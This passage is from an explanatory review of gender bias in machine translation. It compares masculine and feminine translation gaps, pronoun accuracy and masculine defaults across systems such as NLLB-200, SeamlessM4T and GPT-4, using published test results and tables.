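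Sometimes the masculine version is translated worse. NLLB-200 correctly translated the Spanish "Soy ama de casa" ("I'm a homemaker", said by a woman) into Catalan, but it translated the masculine "Soy amo de casa" as "Sóc el senyor de casa", which means "I'm the lord of the house".

### Why the gap is larger out of English

The best-known figures for Spanish, Slovak and Catalan come from translation out of English. Each English source sentence had only one version, and the researchers compared its translation with both a masculine and a feminine reference. Scores against the masculine reference were on average more than 8 spBLEU higher. The gap was largest in Arabic (26.4), followed by Spanish (22.6), Slovak (17.6) and Catalan (16.5). Of these four languages, only Arabic also has one of the largest gaps in translation into English.

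A lower score for feminine sentences means different things when translating out of English and into it. "I'm an alcoholic" doesn't show the speaker's gender, so NLLB-200's translation, "Yo soy un alcohólico", is correct, but it loses points against the feminine reference, "Yo soy una alcohólica". A large gap out of English therefore shows that the model defaults to the masculine when gender is open, not that it translates badly. Into English, the masculine and feminine versions should produce the same sentence, so a lower score for the feminine usually does mean a worse translation. The figure of 22.6 for Spanish doesn't measure how well a program translates a Spanish woman's words into English.

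NLLB-200 seldom chose the feminine. When the researchers accepted either reference, the average score was only 0.7 points higher than with the masculine reference alone. They attribute this gain to stereotyped choices, such as "Yo soy una ama de casa" for "I'm a homemaker".

The table shows how the four languages did as targets for English and as sources for all the other languages in the analysis.

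| Language | Gap out of English (spBLEU) | Average gap as a source (spBLEU) | Masculine versions | Feminine versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 26.4 | 11.4 | 325 | 168 |
| Spanish | 22.6 | 4.9 | 225 | 229 |
| Slovak | 17.6 | 4.2 | 156 | 156 |
| Catalan | 16.5 | 2.6 | 224 | 224 |

English is only one of the targets in the third column. Most of the others have grammatical gender, so those averages reflect both poor translation and the choice of a masculine form. Even so, the gaps for Spanish, Slovak and Catalan are much smaller when they are the source.

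### Later tests in both directions

Tan and colleagues built a much larger successor in 2024, with about six million sentences in eight languages. To measure the effect of gender, they used only the sentences about a "veteran" or "kid", or the plurals, because these had both a masculine and a feminine translation. Five of the languages have grammatical gender (French, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish), and they tested NLLB-200 on four of those. The model scored 3.88 chrF higher on masculine versions than on feminine ones when translating into English, and 12.24 higher against the masculine reference than the feminine one when translating out of English.

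The gap in translations into English varied a lot by topic. It was 17.73 chrF for sentences that mentioned a nationality, 11.32 for political views and 9.09 for disability and other descriptions of ability, but smaller for age, race and ethnicity. So although the average gap was about 4, the feminine version did much worse in some kinds of sentence.

Meta also tested SeamlessM4T, which translates speech as well as text, on the 2023 sentences. A speech synthesiser read the masculine and feminine versions aloud, and SeamlessM4T translated the recordings into written English. It scored 54.3 chrF on the masculine versions and 52.4 on the feminine ones. The masculine versions scored higher in 15 of the 18 source languages. OpenAI's speech model Whisper had a similar average gap, and its largest gap was 5.3 points, in Spanish.

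| Test | Score | Gap into English | Gap out of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa-jussà and colleagues, NLLB-200, text | spBLEU | 3.8 | 8.7 |
| Tan and colleagues, NLLB-200, text | chrF | 3.88 | 12.24 |
| SeamlessM4T, speech to text | chrF | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| SeamlessM4T v2, speech to text | chrF | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Whisper (with NLLB-200 out of English), speech to text | chrF | 1.7 | 5.3 |

Every gap in the table favours the masculine, and the gap out of English is always more than twice the gap into English. Gaps can be safely compared only within a row, because the rows cover different languages and spBLEU points are not the same as chrF points. When SeamlessM4T produced spoken instead of written translations, the average gaps were almost the same, at 1.9 into English and 4.8 out of it. In written translation from spoken English, its largest gaps were in Catalan (10.3), Slovak (10.1) and Spanish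 (10.0), three of the four languages that stood out in the original test.

The second version of SeamlessM4T, from late 2023, translated into English better overall, and its gap in that direction shrank slightly, while its gap out of English grew slightly. These changes are too small to prove much, but Meta's researchers concluded that improving a model in general can help with the gap into English, while the gap out of English needs methods of its own. In 2026 Rescigno and colleagues still found the masculine default in systems based on large language models, again in translation out of English.

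A model can score equally well on masculine and feminine sentences and still translate them differently. SeamlessM4T v2 translated masculine and feminine versions of a Spanish sentence about Zoroastrian friends into English. The friends became "Austrian people" in the masculine version and "Romanian people" in the feminine one. Each translation gets one word wrong, so a score would show almost no gap, even though changing the friends' gender changed the nationality the model gave them.

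### How far to trust the 2023 figures

The original test used difficult words. The researchers chose 44 of the 118 descriptors because NLLB's translations of them had been the most toxic, 45 because NLLB translated them unreliably, and only 29 at random. Ordinary sentences rarely contain words like "goateed" or "one-percenter", so the gap in everyday text could be smaller. But Tan and colleagues used 514 other descriptors and still found a gap in translations into English, so the choice of words can't be the whole explanation.

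The result for Arabic is the most doubtful. All 325 sentences had a masculine Arabic version, but only 168 had a feminine one. The researchers used neutral or generic versions for the rest, so nearly half of the "feminine" Arabic set wasn't feminine. Latvian, which had the second-largest gap into English, had the same problem, with 325 masculine and 148 feminine versions. Without these two languages, the average gap into English falls from 3.8 to about 2.4 points.

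An example in the paper raises another doubt about the Arabic results. Two sentences about friends in their eighties are labelled masculine and feminine, but both are masculine, and the only visible difference between them is a full stop. NLLB-200 translated them into French differently, as friends "dans les années 80" (in the 1980s) and "dans le quatre-vingt" (in the eighty). If such pairs were common, some of the Arabic gap would have nothing to do with gender.

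Other tests don't confirm the 24-point gap for Arabic either, so it would be unwise to rely on that figure. When translating speech into English, SeamlessM4T did better on the feminine Arabic versions than on the masculine ones. Meta's researchers suspected that they had given the speech synthesiser a different language code for Arabic, but didn't test this. A test of commercial systems on real English sentences, described below, found almost no gap for Arabic.

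Masculine plurals cause a different problem. A program that translates "friends" as "amigos" does what most Spanish writers would do, since the word also covers mixed groups. Costa-jussà and colleagues acknowledge this, and their results for the three patterns suggest that it matters. Those results are averages for translation out of English and appear to include the languages without gendered versions, which would make all three gaps look smaller.

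| Pattern | Masculine reference (spBLEU) | Feminine reference (spBLEU) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have friends who are ..." | 35.7 | 28.3 | 7.4 |
| "What do you think about ... children?" | 29.7 | 26.6 | 3.1 |
| "I'm a ... person" | 29.3 | 28.5 | 0.8 |

The gap is largest for the plural "friends" and almost disappears when one person is speaking. Much of the apparent preference for men may therefore be a preference for the masculine generic.

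The small gap in the last row is misleading too. Tan and colleagues point out that the 2023 test counted "Soy una persona rica" (I am a wealthy person) as feminine because of "persona", although a man could say it too. Counting such sentences as feminine would hide some of a program's preference for the masculine. The 2024 test avoids this by using only sentences with both a masculine and a feminine translation, but it still includes masculine plurals.

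The gap is harder to interpret because masculine plurals also cover mixed groups. "Amigos huérfanos" is therefore probably more common in the training text than "amigas huérfanas", and the model may be worse at rarer forms. Even if that is the cause, someone who writes about female friends still gets the worse translation. In the same paper, two other models also represented the masculine versions as closer in meaning to the English.

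It is also unclear which model the researchers tested. Both papers describe an NLLB-200 model with 3 billion parameters (internal numbers set during training), but link to a version with 600 million. The smaller version is compressed, and smaller models usually translate less well. If the links are right, the tested model was a fifth of the stated size, and larger models from the same years may have had smaller gaps.

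### Errors in words unrelated to gender

The "widows" example raises the question of whether a person's gender often affects how other words are translated. *MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) examined this in translation out of English, using real sentences from Wikipedia instead of sentences built from patterns. Each sentence showed the gender of the person or people it mentioned, for example with "her", and contained no first names. Annotators wrote a second version of each sentence, changing only the gender. Professional translators then wrote a reference translation for each version, and the two references differed only where gender required it.

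The test set had 600 sentences, half masculine and half feminine. Three unnamed commercial systems translated them into eight languages. The researchers scored the translations with BLEU, which works like spBLEU but counts whole words. The masculine sentences scored 9.6 points higher on average. The gap was 11.0 to 11.3 points in Spanish, depending on the system, and 0.2 to 0.4 in Arabic.

Unlike "I'm an alcoholic", these English sentences state the person's gender, so a masculine translation of a sentence about a woman is an error, and some of the gap must come from such errors. To look for other problems, a native German speaker read the German translations of sentences with especially large or small gaps. In most of the sentences with a gap, the quality also differed in parts unrelated to gender, although the English was identical there. This difference was greater when the masculine version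 was better.

One example came from a model that the researchers had trained. The English sentence was "We had to repair our relationship because I wanted my mother back", and a second version replaced "mother" with "father". In the German translation of the "father" version, the reason given means "because I wanted my father", which loses only "back". In the translation of the "mother" version, it means "because I took care of my mother". Both translations give the parent the correct gender, so checking only the gendered words would reveal no error in either.

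This is good evidence that the problem exists, but not that it is common. Only one person checked the translations, in one language, and the researchers had picked the sentences for their unusual scores. The systems are also from 2022. Still, for both "mother" and "widows", the model replaced the intended meaning with another one that people commonly associate with women.

### Newer systems and more natural sentences

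The most recent test is in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026), and includes translation from Spanish into Basque, an almost genderless language. The researchers took 363 Spanish sentences from news articles, children's educational texts and travel guides, and wrote a masculine and a feminine version of each by hand. They also changed any names of people to match, for example from Cristina to Cristian. They did the same with 155 English sentences.

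Fifteen systems translated the masculine and feminine versions of each sentence, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Google Translate. The main score was chrF++, which adds single words and word pairs to chrF. From Spanish, the gaps ranged from 0.43 points in favour of the masculine to 0.49 in favour of the feminine. Only Batua, a Basque translation service, had a statistically significant gap on this score, and it favoured the masculine. The large language models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek did very slightly better on the feminine versions.

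| System | Gap from Spanish (chrF++) | Gap from English (chrF++) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.36 | −0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | −1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | −0.24 | −0.59 |
| Google Translate | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| NLLB-200 (3.3 billion parameters) | −0.49 | −1.50 |
| Batua | 0.43 | −1.00 |

A negative number means the feminine versions scored higher. When translating from English, only Claude Sonnet 4 and NLLB-200 had significant gaps on this score, and both scored higher on the feminine versions.

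NLLB-200 shows no advantage for the masculine here, although a version of it produced the gaps of 2023 and 2024. Newer models therefore can't explain the whole difference, and at least part of it must come from the change in sentences, target language or model size.

Sentence length is one likely reason. A single wrong word lowered spBLEU from 100 to 64 in the seven-piece sentence about orphans, but one in the middle of a 25-piece sentence would lower it only to 89. A few serious mistakes could also go unnoticed in an average over 363 sentences. The older patterns make such errors easy to find but exaggerate how much they affect ordinary writing. Longer sentences give a better idea of overall quality, though their scores can hide an error like "widow".

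Murillo and colleagues also looked at when the gaps appeared, and the clearest effect involved the masculine generic, which occurred in 60% of the Spanish sentences. One sentence begins "Los parisinos tienen reputación de egocéntricos" (Parisians have a reputation for being self-centred). Here "los parisinos" means Parisians in general, whereas "las parisinas" would mean only Parisian women. Three systems were relatively better at the masculine version of sentences like this. A masculine generic moved the gap towards the masculine by 1.88 points for NLLB-200, and by 1.19 and 1.05 points for Elia and Itzuli, two other services that translate Basque.

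The two versions of these sentences don't quite mean the same thing. A fairer comparison would use sentences about one person, such as "Estoy cansado" and "Estoy cansada". The individual words of the English translations would also need checking, since an average score can hide the errors that matter most to the person described.

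## How often do models get "he" and "she" wrong when the source is clear?

Translation programs and language models rarely choose the wrong pronoun when a short passage is about one person and shows that person's gender. In December 2023, Google researchers tested seven systems on 1,744 such passages, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-4, was right 99.1% of the time. All seven did worse when the correct pronoun was "she" than when it was "he", and some often failed on particular constructions. There seem to be no comparable results for models from 2025 and 2026.

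### One person per passage

The passages come from MiTTenS, the test set by Robinson and colleagues that includes the doctor and librarian examples described earlier. It covers 26 languages, including Spanish and Arabic but not Catalan or Slovak. The closest relative of Slovak in the set is Czech. Another 1,888 passages test translation out of English, but the published results cover only translation into English.

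Scores such as spBLEU hardly change when a pronoun is wrong, so Robinson and colleagues check the pronouns directly. Each passage contains only one person with a stated gender. A correct translation about a woman should therefore have "she" or "her" and no "he", "him" or "his", and a short script can check this. The passages run from one sentence to about ten and fall into four groups.

| Group | Passages | Where the difficulty lies |
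|---|---|---|
| Gender Sets | 630 | linking a pronoun to the right word, agreement, and words such as "mother" |
| Synthetic biographies | 640 | keeping the gender right over several sentences |
| Late binding | 252 | Spanish shows the gender only after English needs a pronoun |
| Encoded in nouns | 222 | only a noun such as "aunt" shows the gender |

The Gender Sets are based on mistakes researchers found in public translation systems. One Polish sentence is "Mój przyjaciel jest piosenkarzem, ale kompletnie bez talentu", translated in the test as "My friend is a singer but he is not talented at all". The second half of the Polish has no pronoun or verb, so "he" has to come from the masculine nouns in the first half. "My friend is a singer, but completely without talent" is also a good translation, but a script that looks for gendered pronouns can't score it because it has none.

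The biographies are about invented people, such as Suzanne Abamu, a Congolese theologian. A model can't have been trained on Wikipedia articles about them, so it has to get their gender from the passage. The researchers machine-translated existing English biographies into the other languages, so some source passages may contain translation errors.

The last group covers genderless languages such as Finnish, which still has separate words for a father ("isä") and a mother ("äiti"). In one example, a Bengali passage about an aunt named Sarah is mistranslated as "Sarah is my aunt. I really like his jokes." The word "his" contradicts "aunt", which the model had already produced.

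### The results of December 2023

Robinson and colleagues tested six large language models and the smallest version of NLLB-200 (600 million parameters). They gave the language models a plain instruction, such as "Translate the following text from Turkish to English", and used greedy decoding. The error counts below follow from the percentages if every passage has equal weight.

| System | Overall accuracy | Errors in 1,744 (approx.) | Weakest language | Weakest group | Worst-case accuracy |
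|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.1% | 16 | Lingala | Encoded in nouns | 66.7% |
| PaLM 2 (text-bison-001) | 99.0% | 17 | Indonesian | Late binding | 71.4% |
| PaLM 2 (text-bison-32k) | 98.4% | 28 | Hindi | Late binding | 71.4% |
| NLLB-200 | 98.0% | 35 | Bengali | Encoded in nouns | 28.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.8% | 38 | Spanish | Late binding | 71.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95.9% | 72 | Amharic | Late binding | 42.9% |
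| Mistral 7B | 92.7% | 127 | Lingala | Late binding | 14.3% |

Worst-case accuracy is the lowest score among groups of passages with the same gender, language and type of test. The last three columns are separate findings, so GPT-4's 66.7% does not necessarily come from Lingala.

Every system was less accurate on passages that needed "she" than on those that needed "he", which Robinson and colleagues suggest may reflect how often women and men appear in the training text. For the best systems, the difference must have been small. GPT-4 made only about 16 errors, so if half the passages were about women and all the errors were in those passages, it would still have been right about women 98% of the time. By the same calculation, Mistral 7B's gap could have been up to 15 points. The opposite error also occurs. One German passage calls the writer Tacettin Güntekin a professor and uses "er" (he),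 but the faulty translation has "She was known for her books".

Gemini Pro did worst on Spanish, which is surprising given how much Spanish text is available for training. This is probably largely because the late-binding passages target Spanish, so it has more hard sentences than the other languages in the test. Late binding was also Gemini Pro's weakest group, and the two results may well come from the same errors. The scores therefore don't show that Gemini Pro is worse at translating Spanish than Lingala.

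No system had its worst results in Arabic. That fits the grammar, since Arabic verbs and pronouns usually show the gender needed to choose "he" or "she" in English, but the paper gives no separate score for Arabic.

### What a high average can hide

Late binding was the weakest group for five of the seven systems, but it makes up only about a seventh of the test, so a system can fail there quite often and still have a good overall score. If all of Gemini Pro's 38 or so errors were in late-binding passages, it would have got 15% of that group wrong. If half of those passages are about women and all the errors were in that half, it would have used "he" for the woman in three out of ten late-binding passages about women, with an overall accuracy of 97.8%.

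That is an upper limit, not a finding, but such clusters matter to users. Someone translating a novel full of dropped subjects meets the same construction on every page, so an average over 26 languages is little help in predicting how many pronouns will be wrong.

The worst-case figures are meant to expose such clusters, but they are less reliable than they appear. Six of the seven are multiples of one seventh (14.3% is one in seven, 28.6% is two, 42.9% is three and 71.4% is five), and GPT-4's 66.7% is two in three. This suggests that some groups had seven passages or fewer.

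The paper doesn't list the group sizes, but we can estimate their upper limit from the other results. NLLB-200 made about 35 errors in all. It scored 28.6% on one group, which means it got five in seven passages wrong, so that group can't have had more than about 49 passages. If the groups were close to that size, it would be a strange coincidence for so many scores to be exact sevenths.

Five correct translations out of seven are weak evidence of a system's true accuracy, because the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 96%. The lowest of many scores can also be low by chance. A system that gets 98% of passages right, whatever their type, has about a 55% chance of making two or more errors in at least one of a hundred groups of seven. Its worst-case accuracy would then be 71.4% or lower. The figures for Gemini Pro and PaLM 2 could therefore be largely due to chance.

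The lowest scores point to some real weakness in NLLB-200, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, because a system with an error rate of 2% would almost never get five passages out of seven wrong by chance. The tables don't show how common such weaknesses are in ordinary text. They also can't be used to rank the best systems, because Gemini Pro and PaLM 2 beat GPT-4 on worst-case accuracy by less than five points, and a single passage in a group of seven changes that group's accuracy by about fourteen points.

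The overall scores have limits. The researchers wrote passages using constructions that had already caused errors, so a model should make fewer errors in ordinary sentences of the same length. But real texts often mention several people, which may make errors more likely. The test also leaves out non-binary people. A script that checks only pronouns would miss other errors, such as "widows" for "orphans".

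### When the clue is in an earlier sentence

Until around 2020, many errors with "he" and "she" occurred because the program translated one sentence at a time. *A Dataset for Studying Gender Bias in Translation* (Stella, 2021) gives the example "Marie Curie nació en Varsovia. Recibió el Premio Nobel en 1903 y en 1911." The faulty English version correctly says that she was born in Warsaw, but its next sentence begins "He received the Nobel Prize". As in the passage about Mario the housekeeper, only the first sentence identifies the person.

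Possessives cause the same error. "Su carrera profesional fue desarrollada en Francia" became "His professional career was developed in France".

Stella and other Google researchers built a test for such errors, the Translated Wikipedia Biographies. It contains the opening 8 to 15 sentences of 138 English Wikipedia articles, which professionals translated into Spanish and German. Of these articles, 126 are about individuals, with one man and one woman for each combination of nine occupations and seven world regions. The other 12 are about rock bands and sports teams. According to Austermann, Linch and colleagues in *Translated Wikipedia Biographies*, the Spanish translators were told to focus on sentences with dropped pronouns. A program that translates the Spanish back into English therefore often has to supply a missing pronoun, perhaps more often than it would with text by Spanish writers.

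Google used the test to compare its older models with new ones that could use the surrounding text. The older models translated sentence by sentence, according to Google's *A Dataset for Evaluating Gender Bias in ML Translation Models*. The new models made 67% fewer gender errors. In the biography of Curie, the older model used masculine pronouns throughout the second paragraph, where the new one used feminine pronouns.

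The 67% reduction is hard to interpret without the error rates, which Google didn't give. Errors could have fallen from 30 in 100 pronouns to 10, or from 3 to 1. Still, we would expect a reduction that large if most of the errors came from missing information. The remaining third shows that having the earlier sentence isn't always enough, because the program must also work out that the same person is the subject of both sentences.

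That second difficulty is much older than neural networks. The early program in *Translation of Pronominal Anaphora between English and Spanish* correctly translated 657 of 775 Spanish pronouns (84.8%) into English. About four fifths of its mistakes began in the step that matches each pronoun to the noun it refers to. Systran, a commercial program in the same comparison, made most of its mistakes on dropped subjects.

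The test includes bands and teams to catch the opposite error. A program that learns to add "he" or "she" wherever Spanish drops a subject may also do so for a football club, and Stella reports that the test uncovered such cases.

This test uses famous people, so a model may know that Marie Curie was a woman without using the first sentence, and it may have seen the English article in training. The biographies in MiTTenS avoid both problems because the people in them are invented. They were not the hardest type of passage for any of the seven systems from 2023, although they are longer than most of the others. This suggests that keeping track of a person's gender across sentences was no longer the main difficulty, provided the system received the whole text. Software that splits a document into sentences before translating it brings the problem back, however good the model is.

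### Two people in the same sentence

When a passage mentions more than one person, a model has to work out whom each pronoun refers to. *Translate With Care* tested this with sentences about two people, translated into English from Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani. All six languages are genderless, so the model has to get the gender from a name or a noun.

In one Indonesian sentence from the test, Isabella likes sport, Ali likes music, and "dia" (he or she) wants to be a professional athlete. The translator has to infer that the aspiring athlete is the one who likes sport, then write "she" because Isabella is a woman's name. A Spanish version of the sentence would pose the same problem, because "quiere ser atleta profesional" has no subject pronoun and can refer to a man or a woman.

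| System | Correct pronoun, two people (*Translate With Care*) | Correct pronoun, one person (MiTTenS) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.3% | 99.1% |
| Google Translate | 55.5% | not tested |
| mBART-50 | 40.2% | not tested |
| SeamlessM4T v2 | 27.2% | not tested |
| NLLB-200 (600 million parameters) | 25.4% | 98.0% |

The two-person column covers only sentences where the context makes the correct pronoun clear. NLLB-200's score fell from 98.0% to 25.4%. Choosing "he" or "she" at random would get about half of the answers right, so choosing the wrong person can't be the only problem. The models also left out parts of these sentences, up to 32% of the text in some cases, along with any pronouns in the missing clauses. (The two GPT-4 scores are for different versions, from June and November 2023.)

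The tests differ in language as well as in the number of people, since MiTTenS includes many languages that mark gender. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage in *Translate With Care*, because it generated most of the English sentences on which the test is based. But NLLB-200's drop is so large that its 98.0% score clearly depended on there being only one person to choose from. GPT-4 did much better, which makes sense if these sentences mainly require an inference about who is doing what.

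### Models of 2025 and 2026

The systems that Robinson and colleagues tested are now several generations old, and the version of Gemini Pro they used was unavailable by June 2024. Developers of newer models have published translation scores, but these mostly measure general quality and don't show how often a model writes "he" for "she". The main results in the Google Translate Research Team's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) are of this kind. Professional translators also marked errors in ten language pairs for the report, but only Japanese to English had English as the target. In that pair, the largest TranslateGemma model did worse than the model it was built on, because it mistranslated names.

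The closest recent test of translation into English is about dropped pronouns in Chinese. In *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?*, Li, Chen and He (2026) had two people judge translations of 120 sentences from sources such as news reports, blogs and telephone calls. The best of seven models, DeepSeek-V3.2, translated 43.6% of the dropped pronouns correctly, and the others translated 35% to 40% correctly. The only statistically significant difference was between DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1.

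These figures aren't directly comparable with the 99.1%, because Li and colleagues counted every kind of error with a dropped pronoun, including "it" for "they" or "I" for "you". A model can also get the gender right by accident: in a report about two women gymnasts, it could credit the medal to the wrong one and still write "she". Chinese gives a translator less help than Spanish does, and the two OpenAI models in the test were "mini" versions, which the researchers chose to save money. Still, the result shows that models of 2025 had trouble working out who a missing subject was, which they must do to handle late binding and sentences with two people.

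*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) tested translation out of English, using sentences in which a pronoun shows the gender of someone with a job. The models were again more accurate about men than about women. TowerInstruct's accuracy for women improved from 23.3% to 52.0%, but almost half of the women still weren't given a feminine form. Models designed like most chatbots were not generally better than older translation models. A person's gender affects many more words in a language with gender agreement than in English, so these percentages can't be applied to translation into English.

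The 2023 scores therefore can't be assumed to hold for current models. The best systems in 2023 made so few errors on MiTTenS that newer ones may well get nearly everything right, but nobody seems to have published their results. Testing them would take little work, since the passages are public and a script does the scoring. However, a model's training text may include the passages and their correct translations. Robinson and colleagues put marker strings in the files so that developers can check for this.

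## What do models choose when the source does not say?

When nothing in the source shows a person's gender, translation programs and language models usually write "he". They write "she" more often for jobs and feelings that people associate with women, such as nursing and sadness. Only some systems regularly avoid the choice. Nearly all the evidence comes from genderless languages such as Turkish and Hungarian, and much of it predates 2025. How biased a result looks depends on what the researchers count as unbiased.

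### Why the tests start from genderless languages

The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he", "she" or "it", so it leaves gender unstated, as a dropped subject or "su" does in Spanish. The same is true of every Turkish sentence about one person, unless a name or a word like "mother" shows the person's gender. A researcher can therefore fill in a single pattern, "o bir ..." (he or she is a ...), with hundreds of jobs.

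Most Spanish job nouns show the person's gender, so the Turkish sentence "O bir doktor" ("he or she is a doctor") would have to be "es médico" or "es médica". Only sentences with nouns like "pianista" leave the gender open, as the Turkish does. Slovak has even fewer of these, since most of its job titles come in pairs, such as "lekár" and "lekárka" for a doctor.

The comparison between Turkish and Spanish works better for verbs and some adjectives. One Turkish test sentence, "Geldiğinde biraz üzgündü", means that he or she was a little sad on arriving. The Spanish "Estaba un poco triste cuando llegó" doesn't show the person's gender either, because "triste" has only one form. If the person had been angry, "enfadado" or "enfadada" would have shown it. Turkish tests can therefore show what a model does when the source gives no clue to gender, but not how often that happens in Spanish, where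 the next adjective may supply one.

### Doctors, nurses and a thousand other jobs

In 2017 Google Translate turned "o bir doktor" into "he is a doctor" and "o bir hemşire" into "she is a nurse", although both Turkish sentences use the same pronoun, "o". The example became well known through a paper in *Science* by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, which Princeton University's *Biased bots* describes. Their experiments measured associations between words, and the two translations were only an illustration. StatsChat (2016), a statistics blog, had already discussed the same sentences, accepting "he", "she" and "they" as correct translations of "o" and commenting that the program's answers were clearly wrong somehow but hard to improve on. According to *Investigating Gender Bias in Turkish Language Models* (2024), translations of the two sentences into Spanish, Russian, German and French were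 also stereotyped.

In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018), Prates, Avelar and Lamb took 1,019 job titles from US employment statistics and put each into a short sentence in 12 languages. They translated the sentences into English with Google Translate in April 2018. Google Translate used "he" in 58.9% of them, "she" in 11.8% and a neutral pronoun in 15.9%. In the rest, the researchers couldn't identify a pronoun. Among the translations with "he" or "she", one in six had "she". By the paper's average, women made up 41.3% of the workers in these jobs.

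The results varied widely by language.

| Source language | "He" | "She" | Neutral pronoun | No pronoun identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 88.4% | 3.8% | 0% | 7.8% |
| Japanese | 66.9% | 0% | 24.4% | 8.6% |
| Turkish | 62.8% | 2.7% | 18.7% | 15.7% |
| Hungarian | 58.3% | 34.3% | 0% | 7.4% |
| Finnish | 56.6% | 34.4% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Basque | 5.5% | 0.4% | 58.6% | 35.5% |

Basque is the exception, and its test sentence was the only one of the 12 without a subject, which makes it the closest match for the Spanish "Es pianista". The missing subject may have made the program less likely to write "he", but this is weak evidence because Prates and colleagues suspected that the program translated Basque poorly in general.

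The results by type of job show both the masculine default and stereotyped choices. In science, technology, engineering and mathematics, "he" outnumbered "she" by 71.6% to 4.2%. In healthcare, "she" was more common than in most other fields, but "he" still outnumbered it by 49.6% to 23.3%, although women held at least three quarters of US healthcare jobs. "She" significantly outnumbered "he" for healthcare workers only in translations from Finnish and Hungarian. Some of the Hungarian result may be correct translation, because the paper's example of a nurse is "ápolónő", which contains "nő", the word for a woman.

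In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Farkas and Németh (2020) left such words out of their test of 742 Hungarian job titles. Google Translate already offered both "he" and "she" for single sentences, a feature that Google (2018) had introduced with Turkish examples. Farkas and Németh ran their test in April 2020 by translating a whole document, which still gave one pronoun per sentence, although the Santa Fe Institute describes the doctor and nurse problem as fixed.

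The study compared the pronouns with employment figures for Hungary and the United States, and with a survey of 1,000 Hungarian adults. The survey covered 100 of the jobs, and 200 people rated each one on a six-point scale from very masculine to very feminine. A pronoun counted as wrong if it didn't match the gender of most workers in the job, or the way people saw the job.

| Compared with | Wrong pronouns overall | "He" where "she" was expected | "She" where "he" was expected |
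|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian employment | 35% | 67% | 14% |
| US employment | 44% | 73% | 22% |
| Hungarian survey | 20% | 50% | 4.5% |

The program made errors in both directions, but far more often to women's disadvantage. It also matched people's ideas about jobs better than it matched the workforce. The survey covered fewer jobs, which explains part of the difference in the table, but for those same 100 jobs, 30% of the pronouns were wrong according to Hungarian employment figures. Only 20% of respondents said they had judged a job by its numbers of men and women, so their ideas were not simply estimates of who does the work.

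A single translation is poor evidence of which pronoun a model tends to choose. Farkas and Németh found that capitalizing the first letter of the sentence, or leaving out the optional Hungarian word for "a", could change the English pronoun. Adding "good" or "bad" before the job affected the pronoun less than the job itself did.

### One statistician, several verdicts

Google Translate wrote "he" for a Hungarian statistician, although 73% of statisticians in Hungary were women. To score this, Farkas and Németh counted the percentage of workers whom the chosen pronoun didn't fit. "He" has an error of 73 and "she" an error of 27. Since a program that always gives the same answer can't do better than 27, the bias score is the extra error divided by that minimum:

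(73 − 27) / 27 = 1.7

Always writing "she" scores 0, which counts as unbiased, even though it would be wrong for 27 of every 100 statisticians. A program that chose at random and wrote "she" 73 times in 100 would match the workforce's gender split exactly, but it would be wrong more often, for an average of 39.4 statisticians in 100 (0.73 × 27 + 0.27 × 73). The same formula would give it a score of 0.46. The score therefore rates always writing "she" as less biased than matching the workforce. It suits a program that gives one fixed answer, as Google Translate did, but not a chatbot that samples its words.

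Other researchers would judge the statistician differently. The table assumes 100 sentences about statisticians whose gender the source doesn't show.

| Standard for an unbiased result | "He" every time | "She" every time | "She" 73 times in 100 | "They" every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of "he" and "she" | biased towards men | biased towards women | biased towards women | no imbalance |
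| The real share of women in the job | biased towards men | biased towards women | exact match | no gender to compare |
| The more common gender in the job | biased (1.7) | unbiased (0) | somewhat biased (0.46) | no score |
| No gender that the source doesn't give | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |

Equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns are easy to check for and require no employment data. But a program would count as biased under that standard if its pronouns for carpenters reflected who actually does the job. Prates and colleagues argued that a program should reproduce no more inequality than society already has. The result then depends on which society is used for comparison. The pronouns that Farkas and Németh collected were wrong more often when compared with American employment figures than with Hungarian ones, although the two comparisons didn't cover exactly the same jobs.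 The texts a model learned from may describe either country or neither.

Employment figures are also weak evidence about the individual in a sentence. A program that always follows the majority will call every female carpenter "he". In a letter about a particular person, a program can avoid guessing only by using "they" or offering a choice of versions. The figures are more useful for judging a large number of translations, where researchers can use them to check whether a program exaggerates an existing gender imbalance.

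*Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2026) proposes looking at the model's uncertainty, which should be low when there is one correct translation and high when the source is ambiguous. By this standard, a model does well on an ambiguous source if it gives "he" a probability of 51% and "she" 49%. But if it always outputs the more probable word, its users will only see "he".

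### Sentences with a man and a woman

The real shares of men and women hardly matter when the sentence itself mentions one man and one woman. About 60% of the sentences in *Translate With Care* do this without indicating which of the two the pronoun refers to. The accuracy figures in the previous section come from the remaining sentences, which do indicate it. In one Turkish example, Sally and Adam are rivals, and "o" ("he" or "she") runs faster. All the widely available systems in the comparison wrote "He runs faster".

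The table shows the pronouns for the 1,593 open sentences in which a stereotype might affect the choice, averaged over six source languages.

| System | "He" | "She" | "They" | "One" | Other or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 75.3% | 19.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 60.2% | 22.3% | 13.0% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| SeamlessM4T v2 | 57.4% | 27.3% | 6.2% | 0.1% | 9.0% |
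| mBART-50 | 51.1% | 38.9% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 6.9% |
| NLLB-200 (600 million parameters) | 47.2% | 46.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 5.3% |

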